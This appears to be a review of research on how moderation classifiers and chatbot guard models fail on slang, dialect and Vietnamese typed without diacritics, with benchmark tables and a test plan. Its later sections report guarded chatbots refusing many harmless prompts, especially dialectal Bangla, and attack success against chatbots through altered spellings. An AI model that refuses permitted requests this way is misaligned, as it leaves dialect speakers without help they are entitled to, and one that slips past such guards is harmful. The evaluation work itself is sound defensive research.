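| Abbreviations | 240 | 59% | 72% |
| Ciphers and other fixed rules | 63 | 59% | 95% |
| An ordinary word with a new agreed meaning | 128 | 56% | 71% |

Altered letters gave GPT-5.4 relatively little trouble, as in the algospeak experiment on English misinformation. Abbreviations were nearly as hard as ordinary words with new meanings. Teencode uses many abbreviations, so a model that can read *d4y* may not be able to read *vc*. The posts were in English, however, and the team warns that because its own taxonomy defines these categories, the gains within them may look larger than they are.

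The same models did worse on 800 Chinese reviews from Google Maps, about half of which used coded language. Without a taxonomy, DeepSeek V4 classified about 55% of them correctly, GPT-5.4 about 58% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 72%. Labelling every review ordinary would have been correct 51% of the time. The new taxonomy raised the three models to 63%, 70% and 81%, although nobody had adapted it to Chinese. Restaurant and shop reviews differ from TikTok captions in much more than language, so the drop from English to Chinese can't be attributed to the language, let alone the spelling.

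Even a perfect detector of coded language would not be enough to moderate posts well on its own, because harmless posts can contain coded language too. People who write "DV" may be survivors of domestic violence who fear that the platform will hide their posts if they use the full term. Firoozfar and colleagues suggest using such a detector for early screening and having other models or people judge whether the post is harmful.

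### Youth slang: familiar spelling, new meaning

The phrase "let him cook" is spelled correctly, but its meaning depends on context. It means roughly "let him get on with it, he's good" when said about a skilled video game player, but it's mockery when said about a player who has just made an empty boast. Restoring diacritics or looking up abbreviations can't show which meaning is intended.

In *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025) collected 100 expressions used by Generation Alpha, people born from 2010 to 2024. They tested 24 children aged 11 to 14, 18 parents, 12 professional content moderators and four language models on what each expression means, how its meaning depends on the setting, and whether it can be harmful.

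| Group or model | Meaning | Setting | Possible harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Children | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| Moderators | 72% | 45% | 38% |
| Parents | 68% | 42% | 35% |
| Claude | 68% | 56% | 42% |
| GPT-4 | 64% | 52% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 49% | 36% |
| Llama 3 | 58% | 42% | 33% |

Moderators and models were about equally bad at recognising possible harm. If that holds more widely, asking a human moderator to review slang that a classifier can't classify won't help much unless the moderator knows the slang.

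The comparison isn't quite fair to the adults or the models. Young people had approved the interpretations that counted as correct, which gave the children an advantage. The children also saw screenshots and explained the expressions in their own words, while the adults filled in an online questionnaire and the models received each expression without the surrounding conversation. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. GPT-4 scores 52% on setting overall but 59–67% in each of the three types of setting, which is impossible, and the other three models show the same pattern. The rough ranking of children above everyone else is believable, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

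Translation systems also mistranslate slang. In *The Evolution of Gen Alpha Slang*, Ishita and Mamidi (2025) had four systems translate more than 100 slang terms from English into Hindi. About 89% of the errors came from missing a cultural meaning. "Bet", which young people use to agree to something, became the Hindi word for a gamble, and "GOAT", short for "greatest of all time", became the animal.

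New spelling and new meaning can't always be separated. "GOAT" is an abbreviation, but it also spells an existing word, much as *ngủ* does without its mark. Shortened forms were the study's largest group, with 29 terms. The study covers translation, not moderation, so it can't show how often such a misunderstanding would change a verdict.

People who understand every word of a remark can still disagree about whether it hurts. In *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 66 Chinese people aged 13 to 21 to report and label remarks they found toxic, and kept the 5,092 that adults had judged harmless. The participants were more tolerant of remarks from friends than from strangers, but when they found a friend's remark toxic, they tended to consider it more dangerous.

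Automated systems were poor at predicting these judgements. Perspective was right 44% of the time. The classifier MetaHateBERT was right 57% of the time, but only because it labelled almost every test remark toxic, and about 57% of them were. Five large language models were right between 50% and 64% of the time. Telling the models the reader's age and gender, along with other relevant features such as who had made the remark, raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61% to 68% and Qwen2.5's from 54% to 66%.

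Scores like these were almost guaranteed, because adults had judged every toxic remark in the dataset harmless, and Perspective was trained mostly on adults' labels. A platform has to decide whose judgement counts before it can call such a score an error. More than half of the participants were also 19 or older, so the results are weaker evidence about children.

A low score can also mean that a system was built to detect something else. In *YouthSafe*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested moderation tools on conversations between young people and chatbots, some real and some generated by a language model. F1 scores ranged from 0.09 for OpenAI's moderation service to 0.73 for Aegis, an open guard model. But the dataset includes risks such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, which general moderation tools often have no category for. The 0.09 is therefore very weak evidence about whether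 OpenAI's service can process the way teenagers write.

### Harmless speech flagged as abuse

Besides missing insults, classifiers also flag harmless speech. Researchers have studied this second error most in African American English, which has its own vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation. Writers often spell words to reflect that pronunciation.

Two studies from 2019 drew attention to the problem. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes the better known one, by Maarten Sap and colleagues. Sap's team found that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The training labels were part of the cause. Annotators labelled fewer of the tweets offensive when the team told them which dialect each tweet was probably in.

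The other study is *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019). Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained a simple classifier on each of five sets of labelled tweets, then ran all five classifiers on tweets from two groups of users. A language model built from tweets and census data had sorted the users by whether their vocabulary was typical of Black or white neighbourhoods. The table gives the share of tweets that received some of the negative labels.

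| Training data | Label | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Davidson et al. (2017) | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| | Hate | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Founta et al. (2018) | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |
| | Hate | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Waseem and Hovy (2016) | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Golbeck et al. (2017) | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |

Nobody checked which of the flagged tweets were really abusive, so these percentages aren't false alarm rates. If one group swears more, a classifier that treats swearing as offensive will flag that group's tweets more often. Davidson and colleagues partly dealt with this by comparing only tweets that contained the same word, a reclaimed slur in one comparison and a common sexist insult in another. The gaps mostly shrank but didn't disappear, so vocabulary seems to explain only part of the difference. Davidson and colleagues also argue that white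 users should, if anything, post more racist hate speech than African Americans, who are often its targets.

Neither study isolates the effect of spelling, because Black-aligned and white-aligned tweets also differ in words, grammar and subject. To isolate it, a study would have to standardize the spelling of tweets in African American English without changing their words or grammar, then run the same classifier on both versions.

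HateCheck is a cleaner test of meaning because some of its harmless sentences use the same slurs as its hateful ones. In these harmless sentences, members of a group use a slur positively about themselves or their friends. Sabadin and colleagues point out that the four systems in the original test classified only about 18–40% of them correctly, though they classified harmless swearing almost perfectly. This is probably because training data contains plenty of friendly swearing but few friendly slurs. Context also matters for drag queens, who often trade mock insults. A 2021 study by Thiago Dias Oliva and colleagues found that a widely used scoring service rated many prominent drag queens' Twitter accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

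The problem persists, though some of the newer figures are hard to interpret. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that toxic-bert, a popular open classifier, gave text in African American English toxicity scores 1.8 times as high on average as those for standard American English. Its "identity hate" scores were 8.8 times as high. But a score that rose from 0.1% to 0.88% would also be 8.8 times as high, and no platform would remove a post at either score. The threshold determines which posts get flagged, and Ghimire's accompanying teaching tool lets people change it and see the effect.

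Dialect may affect chatbots as well as the classifiers on social networks. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research showing that toxicity filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American English from the text used to train language models, leaving it in 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major collections. It also cites a finding that reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, are about 4% less accurate on African American English and often prefer standard English. Either problem could make a chatbot more likely to misread or refuse a harmless request in dialect, but the cited findings are not about refusals.

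The same people can have harmless posts wrongly flagged and receive abuse that classifiers miss. Sabadin and colleagues tested this in eleven languages with five open systems, ranging from a keyword list to two current guard models. They measured how well each system ranked hateful sentences above similar-looking harmless ones, and compared this with how well an individual native speaker told them apart. The systems did worse than the native speaker in 51 of the 55 system-language combinations. One system made both kinds of error most often in the same language. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and romanized Hindi.

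The romanized Hindi result is consistent with the paired tests, but the study didn't test the same sentences in Devanagari, so we can't tell whether the Latin letters caused it. Two of the study's three authors work for the company Tuteliq AB, but the systems and test sentences are public, so other researchers can check the results.

Their most useful warning is against reporting false alarms alone. A system that can't process a language may flag almost nothing in it, and so appear to treat its speakers very fairly. OpenAI's moderation service is an extreme example. It caught none of the harmful Burmese prompts in tests by Tasawong and colleagues, but an audit that counted only wrongly flagged Burmese prompts would have given it a perfect score.

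### What platforms' records can show

The best-known reports on working platforms concern far larger failures than misread spelling. Sabadin and colleagues cite two. In a 2018 assessment commissioned by Facebook, the consultancy BSR concluded that the company hadn't done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. In 2023 Amnesty International reported that Meta's moderation had failed to detect and properly handle posts against Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia, while its algorithms spread them further.

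Both reports are evidence of a gap between languages, with terrible consequences, but neither can show how much of the failure was due to written form. A platform with too few moderators who know a language, or no classifier for it, will also miss incitement that is spelled correctly. The paper on AfriHate, a collection of hate speech data in 15 African languages, also mentions documented cases of the opposite error in the Global South, where keyword filters removed posts without regard to context. Accounts of cases like these don't include error rates.

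Official statistics are too coarse to show how informal spelling affects moderation. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is in each official EU language. A single figure for Greek covers posts in Greek letters and posts in Latin letters, so a system could do well on one and badly on the other without the difference being visible. Vietnamese, Bangla, Hindi and Arabic aren't official EU languages, so the requirement doesn't cover them.

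Appeals data covers only some moderation errors. When a platform restores a post after an appeal, it has found a false alarm, but many people never appeal, and no one appeals against a harmful post that stayed up by mistake.

A platform could measure how spelling affects its classifier on its own users' posts. For Vietnamese, it could take a random sample of recent posts and use a short program to sort them by whether they contain diacritics. Native speakers would label the posts with the surrounding conversation in view, and the platform would count misses and false alarms separately for each group. People who type without diacritics may write about different things, so the platform should then strip the marks from the posts that have them and run its classifier again. It would then have real posts with a matched version of each, which none of the studies of natural data has had.

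## Trials of countermeasures

A platform whose classifier fails on informal text can rewrite the text before classifying it, train the classifier on more kinds of spelling, or check the chatbot's answer as well as the user's message. Researchers have tried forms of all three approaches, but have rarely tested them on the same messages written in several ways.

### Putting the marks back

Training data for diacritic restoration is easy to make, because a developer can strip the marks from correctly spelled text and train a model to put them back. Recent systems use a Transformer, a neural network that can draw on every other word in the sentence when it predicts each one. In *di ngu*, for example, the word *di* makes *ngủ* ("sleep") far more likely than *ngu* ("stupid"). Nong (2026) reports that a Transformer restored Vietnamese more accurately than an older type of network and attributes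 this to the Transformer's use of distant context.

The developers of nrl-ai's *vn-diacritic-vit5-base*, a free restoration model from 2026, tested it on four kinds of text:

| Text | Sentences | Words correct | Time per sentence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Legal prose | 72 | 99.5% | 0.27 s |
| Business and news | 55 | 96.1% | 0.15 s |
| Conversational | 300 | 94.2% | 0.10 s |
| Literary | 800 | 90.0% | 0.16 s |

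The model got about one word in 17 wrong in the conversational text, which comes from Tatoeba, a collection of example sentences. None of the four sets contains social media comments.

One wrong mark can change a verdict in either direction:

| Writer means | Writer types | Model restores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nó ngu* ("He's stupid") | no ngu | *Nó ngủ* ("He's asleep") | The insult disappears |
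| *Nó ngủ* ("He's asleep") | no ngu | *Nó ngu* ("He's stupid") | An insult appears |

As with the restored Korean reviews, a moderator who sees only the restored sentence can't tell that the model guessed.

Restoration also discards the model's uncertainty. In the earlier invented example, 20 of 100 messages containing *ngu* were insults and 80 were about sleep. A restoration model with no other clues should always choose *ngủ*, which would be right 80% of the time but would hide all 20 insults from the classifier. Giving the classifier both the original and the restored text would be safer, as would giving it several restorations with their probabilities.

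Restoring diacritics can still help because the restoration model was trained on far more text than the classifier. The nrl-ai model was trained on about 595,000 pairs of text with and without diacritics, while ViHSD has about 24,000 labelled training comments.

In *Diacritics generation and application in hate speech detection on Vietnamese social networks*, Le-Hong (2021) describes two models that restore diacritics using the sound structure of Vietnamese syllables, and reports that they made hate speech detection more accurate. The abstract doesn't give the size of the improvement. Higher accuracy could mean fewer false alarms, fewer misses or both, so the claim is weak evidence that restoring diacritics catches more hate speech.

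General language models can restore marks too, but their results vary widely between languages. GPT-4o-mini got 95.4% of words right on nrl-ai's Vietnamese business text. In *TDR* (2026), a Tagalog dataset, models without special training restored the ambiguous words correctly in at most 0.74% of sentences. Tagalog writers rarely use these marks, so the models had probably seen few examples. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Diacritic Restoration in Romanian Texts* (2025) compares each model with an "echo" that returns the text unchanged. *Yo-ByT5* (2026), a paper on restoring marks in Yorùbá, reports that several models did worse than the echo. The echo would be much easier to beat in Vietnamese, where most words carry marks.

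The nrl-ai model has 220 million parameters, more than twice as many as ViSoBERT, so restoring a comment could take more computing than classifying it. The model adds marks but never changes letters, so it can't turn *ko* into *không*. nrl-ai also advises against using it on text with many emoji or mixed scripts, both of which are common on social media.

### Rewriting slang in standard Vietnamese

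Lexical normalization replaces informal spellings with standard ones. In 2023, Nguyen and colleagues trained models on 2,181 Vietnamese comments paired with standard versions. The best model first replaced every word that had only one known standard form, then used context to choose among the possibilities for the rest. Its F1 score on words that needed changing was 58.3. Two human annotators chose the same replacement about 74% of the time.

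The team then trained two simple hate speech classifiers, once on the original comments and once on the normalized ones. Accuracy rose by 2.3 points for both, and macro-F1 rose by 5.8 points for one and 7.0 for the other. But this experiment used only 438 comments, with a tenth of them for testing. The published scores correspond exactly to these counts:

| Classifier | Correct, original (of 44) | Correct, normalized (of 44) | Offensive or hateful caught, original (of 11) | Offensive or hateful caught, normalized (of 11) |
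|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Text-CNN | 34 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| GRU | 33 | 34 | 0 | 1 |

Each improvement amounts to one more comment classified correctly. Before normalization, the GRU classifier labelled every comment clean. With only about 350 training comments, neither classifier had learned much, so the trial can't show whether normalization helps an accurate one. In the larger ViSoBERT test, rules that rewrote teencode raised hate speech scores by less than half a point.

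Later projects have more data. *ViLexNorm* (Nguyen, Le and Nguyen, 2024) contains 10,467 comment pairs and reports that a model trained on them helped with other language tasks. *ViSoLex* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2025) offers open-source software for normalizing Vietnamese social media text. Normalization may still not help moderation, because standardizing spelling can erase clues that moderation needs.

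Expanding abbreviations can change a comment's tone. In Vietnamese, *t* ("I") can stand for *tôi*, *tớ* or *tao*. *Tôi* is neutral, while *tao* is normal between close friends but aggressive towards a stranger. A program that always expands *t* to *tôi* could therefore make a hostile comment look polite. Names can also be mistaken for abbreviations, as when one annotator in the 2023 project expanded *abe*, a streamer's name, to *anh bé*.

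The main drawback is that the work relies on human annotation, which soon goes out of date. Five annotators spent about two weeks on the 3,400 comments used to make the 2023 dataset. Buaphet and colleagues describe Vietnamese data drawn from 2023 comments and annotated by six people aged 20 to 22. A model trained on that data will handle that group's slang better than the slang teenagers use now.

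### Training on informal text

Developers can train the classifier on text that looks like comments instead of making comments look like news articles. In *ViHateT5*, Nguyen (2024) collected 10.7 million comments from VOZ, a forum popular with young Vietnamese people. Nguyen trained the ViHateT5 model first on these comments, to teach it general language patterns, and then on labelled hate speech data. The table gives macro-F1 scores on ViHSD's Facebook and YouTube comments and on comments from a news site, where people tend to write more formally.

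| Model | Main source of its general training | Facebook and YouTube | News site |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| XLM-RoBERTa | Web pages in 100 languages | 65.1 | 71.5 |
| PhoBERT, version 2 | Vietnamese Wikipedia, news and web text | 66.6 | 71.4 |
| ViSoBERT | Vietnamese social media | 67.7 | 71.5 |
| ViHateT5 | VOZ forum | 68.7 | 71.6 |

Training on informal text gave an advantage of 1 to 4 points on the informal comments and almost none on the formal ones, as we would expect if familiarity with the spelling matters. But ViHateT5's one-point lead over ViSoBERT is too small to mean much, since ViSoBERT's own paper reports a score of 68.8 on the same data.

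Collecting more hateful text seems less useful than collecting more informal text of every kind. Nguyen trained another version on 584,000 comments that a classifier had labelled hateful, and it scored 65.8 on ViHSD. A version trained on all 10.7 million comments, about 5.5% of them labelled hateful, scored 68.0. The full collection was also 18 times as large, which may explain the difference.

The training needed moderate computing power, and one professional graphics card was enough. But the paper's main comparisons don't test the same comment in different spellings, so they can't show how much of any loss from missing diacritics this training would prevent.

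A newer paper, *A Deep Learning-Based System for Detecting Inappropriate Language in Vietnamese Text*, reports an F1 score of 92.8% for a version of PhoBERT trained on 300,000 comments. It claims a 24-point lead over ViHateT5, but the PhoBERT score comes from the paper's own balanced dataset and the ViHateT5 score from ViHSD, where most comments are clean, so the gap is little evidence of which model is better.

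The evidence is stronger for including every written form in the labelled training data, as in the training of the Bangla classifier BanglaShield. This would take little work in Vietnamese, because a developer could add a copy of each labelled comment without its diacritics and keep the label. The classifier still couldn't distinguish an insult from a comment about sleep if the two looked the same without diacritics.

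Teencode copies need more care because, as with the Korean rules, a team that uses one slang dictionary to create both the training and test comments will mostly measure how well the classifier has learned that dictionary.

### Translating into English first

Guard models usually work best in English, so an operator could translate each message into English before screening it. In *X-Guard*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) built a system with three parts. The first identifies the language, the second translates the text into English, and the third explains in writing whether the text is safe and then labels it.

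They took 500 chatbot responses and used Google's translation service to produce versions in 132 languages. X-Guard was right 97.2% of the time in English but only 70.4% of the time across all the languages. In the languages that Llama Guard 3 officially supports, translation didn't consistently beat a guard that reads the text directly:

| Language | X-Guard accuracy | Llama Guard 3 (8B) accuracy |
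|---|---:|---:|
| English | 97.2% | 92.4% |
| Hindi | 85.0% | 72.8% |
| German | 82.8% | 79.0% |
| Portuguese | 81.6% | 80.2% |
| Thai | 81.0% | 75.0% |
| Italian | 73.1% | 80.4% |
| Spanish | 70.8% | 80.6% |
| French | 70.4% | 87.2% |

X-Guard's safety model got 97.2% of the responses right in the original English, so its 27-point drop in French must come from translation. Llama Guard lost only about 5 points on the same French text, so the text itself was mostly good enough. Upadhayay and Behzadan also traced low scores in several languages to translation failures. They call X-Guard a proof of concept and warn that it has trouble with native slang.

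X-Guard classified 83% of 100 mixed-language prompts correctly, compared with 62% for Llama Guard. But X-Guard has a component that specifically recognises the kind of mixed prompt used in this test and translates the pieces separately. These prompts differ from ordinary code-switching, where a single sentence may contain two languages.

The translator would have to guess the missing marks in Vietnamese written without diacritics. If it translates *di ngu* literally, as something about stupidity, the safety model can't recover the original meaning. Nobody seems to have tested X-Guard on such text. Translation also requires running a second model on every non-English message, which adds delay.

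### Reading bytes instead of word pieces

A byte-level model reads the bytes in which a computer stores text. It has no vocabulary of word pieces, so an unusual spelling can't break into unfamiliar ones. In the common UTF-8 encoding, *ngu* takes three bytes and *ngủ* takes five, because *ủ* alone takes three.

Processing text as bytes makes the input longer. The question about going to the park takes 70 bytes in standard spelling, but would take 14 tokens with a tokenizer that had a piece for every syllable and the question mark. A standard Transformer compares every position with every other, so an input five times as long requires about 25 times as many comparisons.

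Marked and unmarked Vietnamese also share fewer bytes than one might expect. The letters *ồ* and *o* have no byte in common in the usual encoding. Storing the marks separately would give both letters the same byte for *o*, but it would make the text even longer.

Evidence that byte-level models handle noisy text better is modest. In the TokSuite experiment, byte-level input helped slightly with typos but not with changes to diacritics. *Yo-ByT5* uses a byte-level model with 300 million parameters to restore diacritics in Yorùbá text, because the task is to add marks to individual letters. This is a sensible reason to use bytes for restoration, but it isn't evidence that they improve moderation. A useful trial would train two similar classifiers on the same toxic comments, one using bytes and the other word pieces, and test both on every written form of the comments.

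### Checking the answer as well

An operator can also run a guard model on the chatbot's answer before the user sees it. This could help with informal spelling because a chatbot may answer a question typed without diacritics in standard Vietnamese, which is easier for the guard to classify. An output guard can also pass a confused but harmless reply, whereas an input guard must classify the request before the chatbot has replied.

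In the earlier invented example, 10 of 100 unsafe prompts got past both the input guard and the chatbot's own refusals. An output guard that caught 70% of those answers would let three through. If it also blocked 2% of the 870 answers to safe prompts, about 17 more safe prompts would go unanswered, and the over-refusal rate would rise from 3.3% to 5.2%.

Checking the chatbot's answer also takes time, because the output guard must either wait for the complete answer or read it in parts as the chatbot writes. If the chatbot copies the user's slang or mixed language, the output guard receives the same unfamiliar spelling that the input guard missed.

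X-Guard's test texts were all chatbot responses in standard spelling, and its results show that screening answers can be hard too. No published trial seems to have measured how much protection an output guard adds when users write the same requests in several forms.

### How BanglaVeilGuard reduced attack success to 6.3%

*BanglaVeilGuard* describes a small guard that screens only prompts. It keeps the original text and adds helper versions with consistent character encoding, Bangla hints for common romanized words, labels for each script, and standard forms of frequent misspellings. A simple classifier then counts short sequences of characters and words across all versions and estimates the chance that the prompt is unsafe. The main danger of normalization is that a wrong replacement erases what the user wrote, and keeping the original avoids this.

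The guard refuses a prompt if the estimated chance is at least 43%. It marks a prompt for review if the classifier's confidence in its label is too low. In the experiment, neither kind of prompt reached the chatbot, and the user got a fixed refusal or a request for clarification.

The paper reports that attack success fell from 93.8–100% to 6.3% for three chatbots. It describes a test set of 354 prompts in six written forms, but the scores and their uncertainty ranges match a smaller set of 16 unsafe and 15 harmless prompts in each form (96 and 90 in total). The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

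| Chatbot | Unsafe prompts not refused, no guard (of 96) | Unsafe prompts not refused, guard (of 96) | Harmless prompts refused, no guard (of 90) | Harmless prompts refused, guard (of 90) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90 | 6 | 2 | 40 |
| BanglaLLama | 96 | 6 | 0 | 39 |
| TituLLM | 96 | 6 | 0 | 38 |

The guard blocked more than 40% of the harmless prompts, and 11 of the 15 in dialectal Bangla. The protected chatbot would therefore be nearly useless to someone who writes in a regional dialect, at least for questions like those in the test.

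With the guard, a fourth chatbot, TigerLLM-1B, had an attack success rate of 8.8%, and 39.3% of harmless prompts were refused. Its guarded figures match the full set of 354 prompts and its unguarded figures match the smaller set, so the two aren't directly comparable.

The rates without the guard are also doubtful. A program searched each reply for phrases that signal refusal or redirection and counted an attack as successful if it found none, so a confused reply or a safe answer in unexpected words counted as a success. Claude's replies often hit a limit of 128 tokens, which may have cut off a refusal before it appeared. Some of the prompts labelled unsafe also aren't clearly harmful. One is a question about what protection the chatbot has against attempts to reveal its instructions. The 90 successes counted for Claude may therefore include replies that were not harmful.

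Scoring is much simpler with the guard because the fixed message always counts as a refusal. The fall to 6.3% mainly shows that the guard stopped about 90 of the 96 unsafe prompts. A guard that blocked every prompt would have lowered the rate to zero.

The rule that holds uncertain prompts for review appears to cause much of the over-refusal. The classifier labelled 85 of the unsafe prompts (88.5%) and 18 of the harmless ones (20%) as unsafe. The review rule stopped roughly five more unsafe prompts and 20 more harmless ones, bringing the totals to about 90 and 38. It might be better to send uncertain prompts to the chatbot and check its replies with an output guard.

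The label alone also compares fairly well with existing guards. Qwen3Guard caught 55% of the unsafe prompts and flagged 13% of the harmless ones. However, BanglaVeilGuard was trained on prompts from the same sources as the test prompts, and most of the altered spellings in both sets were generated by rules. Its input also included the name of each prompt's written form, which a deployed system would have to identify.

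### A test plan for a Vietnamese guard model

A company could use the following test to check whether its guard catches fewer unsafe prompts when Vietnamese users write informally. It could run the test before choosing a countermeasure and again afterwards.

Each unsafe prompt in a trial needs to be paired with a harmless one on the same subject, with similar length and wording. For example, a request about breaking into an account could be paired with a question about how to protect one. Some harmless prompts should contain words such as *ngủ*, which look like insults without their diacritics.

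Every prompt should appear in standard spelling and in teencode, each with and without diacritics. A program can remove the marks, including the bar of đ. Native speakers from different regions and age groups should write the teencode, because a slang dictionary can't reproduce the variety of real spelling.

Native speakers who haven't seen the original should read each altered prompt, write down what it means and label it as safe or unsafe. If they can't recover the meaning, the guard's mistake may be unavoidable, and the company should report that prompt separately. The annotators of *ViHOS*, for example, read *đeo* ("wear") as a swearword that had lost its accent. This is reasonable for labelling real posts, but in these trials the company also needs to know how often readers disagree.

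For each form, the company should report recall on the unsafe prompts and the share of harmless twins that the guard flags, using the same threshold throughout. For each altered form, it should also count the prompts that the guard caught only in standard spelling and those it caught only in the altered spelling.

**Sample size.** The number of unsafe prompts depends on how often the guard changes its verdict. Let *b* be the share caught only in standard spelling, *c* the share caught only in the altered form, and *d* = *b* − *c* the drop in recall. The required number is approximately

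n = [z₁√(b + c) + z₂√(b + c − d²)]² / d²

For an 80% chance of detecting a real drop, z₂ is 0.84. For one comparison with a 5% risk of a false finding, z₁ is 1.96. Comparing all three altered forms with standard spelling calls for a stricter value, 2.39, to keep the overall risk at about 5%. To detect a 5-point drop, the company would need:

| Caught only in standard spelling | Caught only in altered form | Unsafe prompts, one comparison | Unsafe prompts, three comparisons |
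|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 7.5% | 2.5% | 312 | 417 |
| 10% | 5% | 469 | 626 |
| 12.5% | 7.5% | 626 | 835 |
| 22.5% | 17.5% | 1,254 | 1,673 |

The Vietnamese tests by Ha and colleagues give a rough idea of which row to use. Without diacritics, about 16% of JEV's answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse, which is close to the second row, and about 40% of LAYA's did, as in the last row. Those models were doing other tasks as well, so the company should first try about 100 prompts to see how often its own guard changes its verdict. The 349 checked harmful prompts in SEA-SafeguardBench would be enough for a single comparison only if the guard changes its verdict as rarely as in the first row.

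With 630 unsafe prompts, the result for text without diacritics might look like this (the counts are invented):

| | Caught without diacritics | Missed without diacritics |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Caught in standard spelling** | 501 | 66 |
| **Missed in standard spelling** | 30 | 33 |

Recall falls from 90.0% (567 of 630) to 84.3% (531 of 630), a drop of 5.7 points with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.7 to 8.7 points. The company can be fairly sure that the guard has got worse, but not that recall has dropped by at least 5 points.

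Detecting a 5-point rise in false alarms requires a similar number of harmless twins. The full test would have 1,260 prompts in four forms, or 5,040 inputs. People would need to write only the 1,260 teencode versions, because a program can produce both unmarked forms.

To test a countermeasure, the company should rerun the same prompts with the restoration model, normalizer or retrained guard in place. The test should include prompts in standard spelling, since a program that repairs informal messages may damage correct ones. If recall on harmful prompts without diacritics rises by 5 points, but the guard's flag rate on the matching harmless prompts also rises by 5 points, a lower threshold might have achieved the same result.
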